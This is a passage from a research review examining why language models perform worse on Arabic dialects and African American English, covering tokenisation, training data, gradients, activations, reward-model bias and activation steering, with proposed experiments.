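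The researchers then asked the models simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, in normal and altered forms. The alterations included spelling mistakes, missing accents, text typed on a foreign keyboard and unusual formatting. On average, they lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy, depending on the tokeniser. When only accents and vowel marks changed, the loss ranged from 33% to 55%.

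The choice of tokeniser can therefore affect how well a model handles unusual spelling, but fertility and tokenisation parity did not explain the differences. The most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokeniser with only 32,000 tokens, all fitted to English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that the model did well because TokenMonster splits a given word more consistently than other tokenisers do. However, the model was less accurate on the normal questions.

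All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, but this meant different amounts of text: about 100 gigabytes for the byte-level model and about 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and concluded that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness. Their questions include regional varieties of Farsi and Turkish, but the main results do not list dialect separately, and misspelled standard words are only a partial substitute for dialect words.

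*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* describes a similar experiment in English that does include dialect. The researchers trained a small model (110 million parameters) for each tokeniser, all on the same kind of text. Some tests required the models to ignore variation, such as recognising that two questions in rule-generated dialect meant the same thing. Others required them to notice it, such as naming the dialect.

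The best tokeniser for one kind of test was not the best for the other, which supports Kanjirangat and colleagues' idea that the tokens useful for identifying a dialect may not be the ones useful for understanding it. How a tokeniser split text into words before joining letters into tokens mattered more than its vocabulary size or training text. Adding dialect text to the tokeniser's training text may therefore help less than changing how it handles spaces, digits and punctuation. This has yet to be tested for Arabic, where one written word can contain a whole phrase.

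The models trained on Moroccan text are indirect evidence. Developers who continue a model's pre-training often keep its tokeniser. If El Mekki and colleagues did so, NileChat-3B's small Moroccan gap shows that much of a gap can disappear without any change in how the text is split. The tokeniser could still matter, because a better one might have let the model learn as much from less text.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

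A decisive experiment would vary the tokeniser and the training text independently. Researchers would fit two tokenisers of the same size, one to a collection that is almost entirely MSA and the other to equal amounts of MSA and Moroccan. They would also prepare two collections for pre-training. One would contain very little Moroccan. In the other, Moroccan translations would replace part of the MSA, so that both contained the same facts. Training a model on each of the four combinations might produce gaps such as these, which are invented:

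| | Little Moroccan text | Much Moroccan text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser fitted mostly to MSA | 8 points | 4 points |
| Tokeniser fitted equally to both | 7 points | 3 points |

In this example, the better tokeniser narrows the gap by one point and the extra text narrows it by four. If the tokeniser mattered mainly when dialect text is scarce, the two figures in the left column would be further apart than those in the right.

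The tokeniser that covers both varieties has less room for MSA words, so the gap could narrow only because the model gets worse in MSA. Researchers should publish both scores as well as the gap. They should also train each combination several times from different starting values, because chance could produce a difference of a point. All models should train on the same amount of text, and one pair should be trained again on the same number of tokens to check that this choice does not determine the result.

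A fifth model could process text as single bytes both during and after training, so it would have no fitted vocabulary that could favour MSA. If its Moroccan gap were as large as that of the other models trained on the same text, an MSA-heavy vocabulary would be an unlikely cause.

A university group could run the experiment if the models are as small as those in *TokSuite*. Models of that size would score close to chance on difficult exams, so the parallel test would need easy questions that they can answer reliably in MSA. It should also include a second MSA wording of each question as a baseline.

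## What the two explanations leave out

Scarce training text and unfavourable tokenisation both concern what goes into a model. Neither explains why a model that can write Egyptian Arabic still answers in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). For that, one has to look at what happens inside the model and in post-training. The evidence can be read in three ways:

- The model has learned the dialect poorly. It should then make mistakes even when something pushes it to use the dialect.
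- The model has learned the dialect but doesn't use what it has learned. A suitable instruction should then bring out good dialect, or help with a dialect question that the model would otherwise get wrong.
- The model favours the standard variety in its answers. It should then give a standard answer a higher probability than an equally good dialect one.

Both explanations can be true at once, since a preference for the standard variety may be why a model doesn't use a dialect it has learned. The right explanation may also differ between understanding a dialect and writing it.

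### Dialect text is harder to predict

Yang ran nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on 1,200 reasoning problems in Standard and African American English. All nine had a higher loss in African American English, by an average of 0.56 nats (natural-log units) per token. A difference of this size means the models gave the actual next token a probability about 1.75 times lower (e^0.56), for example 20% instead of 35%.

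Some of this difference may come from memorised text, because the standard problems are from public tests such as GSM8K and the dialect versions are newer. But the tweets were first written in African American English and then rewritten in standard English, and the models' perplexity was still 2.9 times as high on the originals, so memorised tests cannot be the whole explanation.

The average loss per token is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. When Yang capitalised every other letter of the standard problems, the perplexity fell by 8%, probably because the tokeniser cut the words into short pieces that were easy to predict from one another. The total loss over a whole problem would be a fairer comparison.

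The higher loss suggests that the models have learned African American English less well than Standard English. But predicting the exact wording of a sentence is harder than understanding it, so the loss alone doesn't show that the models misunderstand the problems.

### What the models would learn from each version

The gradient is the list of numbers that determines how a text changes a model's parameters in training. Yang calculated it for both versions of each problem and compared the two lists by their cosine:

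cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine is 1 if two gradients would change the parameters in the same direction, 0 if the directions are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a model with two parameters, the gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8. Real gradients have billions of numbers, so Yang compressed each one to 8,192.

If a model treated the dialect as another way of saying the same thing, the two versions of a problem should have similar gradients. Instead, they were less alike than the gradients of two unrelated standard problems:

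| Compared with a standard problem | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A different standard problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American English | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

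The dialect changed the gradient about as much as deleting 15% of the characters did. But every altered version, even the one with a few wrong letters, scored below the unrelated problem. So the 0.57 must mostly reflect similar form rather than similar content.

Shared problem formats probably raise this baseline. All the problems are multiple-choice questions, the programming problems use the same placeholder function name, and the planning problems repeat the same sentence about the order of steps. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method, divides a gradient into a part common to all documents, a part for the meaning and a part for the wording. Two unrelated problems in the same format can have similar gradients because they share the common part. The dialect versions can score lower if the rewriting changes some of the common part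 or adds a large part for the wording.

A better baseline would pair each dialect problem with a *different* standard problem. If those pairs had a cosine of 0.25, shared meaning would account for the rise to 0.35, but if they also had a cosine of 0.35, shared meaning would make no difference.

The result may also depend on model size. Kazdan and colleagues compared the gradients of English web documents with those of their translations. In weaker models, the gradients mainly reflected surface features such as the language, and some documents were no more similar to their translations than to unrelated documents. In stronger models, documents and their translations became clearly more similar. Yang's largest base model had 12 billion parameters, so models much larger than that might treat dialect versions as more similar.

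The cosine measures the direction of a change, not its benefit, so it doesn't establish Yang's conclusion that dialect content is harder for models to learn from. A different direction could even mean that the dialect text contains something new for the model to learn. The cosine also did not help predict errors. It averaged 0.348 for problems that a model solved in both versions and 0.354 for the rest.

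### Activations while reading

Yang also compared the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes, for standard and dialect versions of the same text. The activations differed most in the first layers, became similar in the middle layers and moved apart again near the last layers, where the model prepares to predict the next token. Misspelled and translated texts followed the same pattern.

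The African American English versions of the reasoning problems produced final activations closer to those of the standard problems than the misspelled or translated versions did, yet they lowered accuracy the most. Similarity to the standard problems' activations is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy.

A simple classifier identified whether a problem was in dialect with at least 99% accuracy, using the model's activations at the moment of answering. When the text was split into single characters, its accuracy was still at least 86%. The activations therefore contain information about the dialect, but this doesn't necessarily cause errors, and a model needs that information to reply in the same dialect.

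### Reward models and the preference for the standard

Post-training could create a preference for Standard English if reward models scored it higher. Yang tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the problem in Standard English and once after the version in African American English.

| Task | Average difference in score | Higher score after |
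|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.43 | Standard English |
| Mathematics | 0.04 | Neither (not significant) |
| Logic | 0.08 | African American English |
| Planning | 0.14 | African American English |

The differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and their direction varied by task. Across all tasks, five reward models significantly favoured Standard English, three favoured African American English and two favoured neither. The research institute Ai2 built two of the reward models from different versions of the same Llama model. The one built from the base version favoured Standard English, and the one built from the post-trained version favoured African American English.

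However, the experiment used dialect only in the problems, not in the answers. Reward models matter in post-training mainly because they rank different answers to the same request. If a reward model scores every answer to a dialect request 0.4 points lower, the ranking stays the same. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reward models push a model towards answering in the standard variety.

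Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. Tokens that occurred only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those that occurred only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence of a preference for dialect, because the two groups of tokens also differ in subject and formality.

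*Rejected Dialects* (2025) comes closer to the right test because it varied the dialect of both the prompt and the continuation. It reports that reward models are biased against African American English. The equivalent test for Arabic would give a reward model one request in Egyptian and two equally good answers, one in Egyptian and one in MSA.

Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage, from tokenisation to the final answer. The experiments find differences at each stage, but because Yang trained no models, they do not show that any one stage causes the accuracy gap. A difference in the reward models, for instance, might not contribute to it.

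### Does MSA dominate inside the model?

One possible reason models answer in MSA is that they convert dialect into something like MSA internally and continue from there. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) tested this on five models with MADAR sentences in MSA and 25 city dialects.

They first checked whether the activations form a separate cluster for each variety. On a scale from 0 (clusters unrelated to the varieties) to 1 (a perfect match), BLOOM averaged about 0.2 and mGPT about 0.1, much lower than for distinct languages. The activations for different varieties therefore overlap heavily, but they still carry some information about the variety. A classifier trained on the activations of single tokens identified the right variety 15% to 25% of the time, compared with 3.8% for guessing.

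Overlap alone doesn't show that MSA dominates. If MSA did dominate, tokens from many dialects should look more like MSA than like their own dialect. The researchers compared each token's fit with its own variety and with each of the other 25. The other variety fitted better in about 30% of comparisons, but no single variety was consistently the better fit. They also calculated how much probability each variety received from the tokens of all the others. An equal division would give each variety 1/26, or 0.038, and all of them, including MSA, were close to that.

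Sallouh and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to answer in MSA is not evidence that it processes dialect through MSA. They did find a directional effect in the middle layers when they applied the same method to distinct languages, so the method can detect such an effect if it is strong enough.

The method could have missed a weaker effect. It compares words in the same position in each sentence, but dialects order words differently. In the MADAR sentence about the small room, MSA begins with "this" and Cairene with "the room", so the method would compare two unrelated words. The samples were also small, at 100 to 400 travel sentences per variety, and none of the five models was a leading commercial one.

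Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained Gemma 3 1B to rewrite MADAR sentences from MSA into the dialects and back. In one version, they added a penalty whenever the activations moved in the directions that best distinguish MSA from the dialects. The penalty improved translation into the dialects by 2.0 points on average, and by 4.9 points for Cairo, on chrF++, a variant of chrF, but it made the model worse at writing MSA.

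The two results are compatible. A model can process dialect without going through MSA and still tend strongly to produce MSA words, and the penalty would weaken that tendency. Elshabrawy and colleagues changed how a model writes, whereas Sallouh and colleagues analysed activations from finished sentences. The improvement was found in one small model, and testing a penalty on randomly chosen directions would help show whether it was related to MSA.

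### Steering by neurons or by a broad direction

If a model has learned a dialect but doesn't use it, changing its activations should make it use the dialect. Elozeiri and colleagues tried this in two ways with ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B. They applied the steering vector described earlier, which is the average difference in activations between dialect and MSA, and they also targeted single neurons, the units in a layer that each compute one number.

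The researchers looked for dialect neurons, meaning those that were often active for at least one variety but rarely for the others. Fewer than 1% of neurons qualified, and most of those were in the later layers. The sets for different dialects overlapped considerably with one another but little with the set for MSA. The researchers then multiplied the activity of the target dialect's neurons while the model was writing, by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. Suppressing the MSA neurons as well did not consistently help.

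They compared both methods with doing nothing and with an explicit instruction to answer entirely in the dialect. These are the ADI2 scores (dialectness multiplied by the probability of the right country) for requests in dialect:

| Model | Method | Egyptian | Moroccan | Saudi | Syrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | None | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| ALLaM | Neurons | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
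| ALLaM | Steering vector | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| ALLaM | Instruction | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Fanar | None | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fanar | Neurons | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fanar | Steering vector | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Fanar | Instruction | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

A plain instruction worked best for ALLaM in all four dialects. A user who wants Egyptian from ALLaM should therefore ask for it explicitly instead of relying on the model to match the dialect of the request.

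Neuron steering helped only in Egyptian and Moroccan, and its ADI2 scores were zero when the request was in MSA. The steering vector still had some effect on ALLaM (0.22 in Egyptian and 0.29 in Moroccan) but much less on Fanar (0.06 and 0.10).

The neurons probably failed because they account for only a small part of what distinguishes a dialect from MSA. In ALLaM, they could reproduce an average of 15.0% of the steering vector, while the same number of randomly chosen neurons could reproduce 11.4%. In Fanar, the figures were 7.5% and 4.2%. Most of the difference between a dialect and MSA is therefore spread over many other neurons.

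Pairs of annotators also rated 300 answers per dialect, model and method from 1 to 5. They did not rate the answers to the explicit instruction. The table shows how the steering vector changed the ratings:

| Model and dialect | Authentic dialect, before | Authentic dialect, after | Fluency, before | Fluency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
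| ALLaM, Saudi | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

ALLaM's answers became much more dialectal with little loss of fluency, except in Moroccan. This is good evidence that ALLaM had learned more Egyptian, Saudi and Syrian than it normally uses. Fanar also wrote more Moroccan with the vector, but its fluency collapsed. Fanar may have learned Moroccan poorly, or the vector may have disrupted its writing in general. The model used as an automatic judge missed this and rated Fanar's steered Moroccan answers higher overall than the unsteered ones.

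The vector had no effect on Fanar's Saudi dialect. The model may know little Saudi, but the method could also explain the result. The researchers had only 2,000 sentence pairs from Riyadh, compared with 12,000 from Cairo, and they did not search for the best layer and strength for Saudi as they did for Egyptian and Moroccan.

### Which reading fits understanding and which fits writing

The evidence favours poor learning as the explanation for gaps in understanding. African American English is harder for models to predict, and NileChat-3B, which had extra training on Moroccan text, had an unusually small Moroccan gap on exam questions. Models may also fail to use some of what they have learned. In Lin and colleagues' study, models generally did better when they first rephrased problems in Standard English, so they could understand more of the dialect than their direct answers showed. A preference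 for answering in the standard cannot explain much of the gap, because picking an option doesn't require a model to write in either variety.

Unused knowledge best explains the gap in writing for dialects that a model has learned fairly well. For example, an instruction or a steering vector was enough to make ALLaM's Egyptian answers far more dialectal. Poor learning remains a likely cause in weaker cases, such as Fanar's Moroccan.

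Models' answers clearly favour MSA, but the cause is unclear. The study by Sallouh and colleagues makes it less likely that the models route dialect through MSA internally. The preference could come from the large share of MSA in the pre-training data or from post-training. Robinson and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found mixed results.

A simple experiment could help separate these two causes. Native speakers would write two equally good answers to each of a set of Egyptian requests, one in Egyptian and one in MSA. Researchers would then calculate the total probability that a model gives each answer before and after post-training. If the base model already favoured MSA as much as the finished assistant, pre-training would be the likelier source. If the preference appeared or grew during post-training, that stage would be responsible for the increase, and developers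 could try to correct it with more dialect answers in the post-training data.
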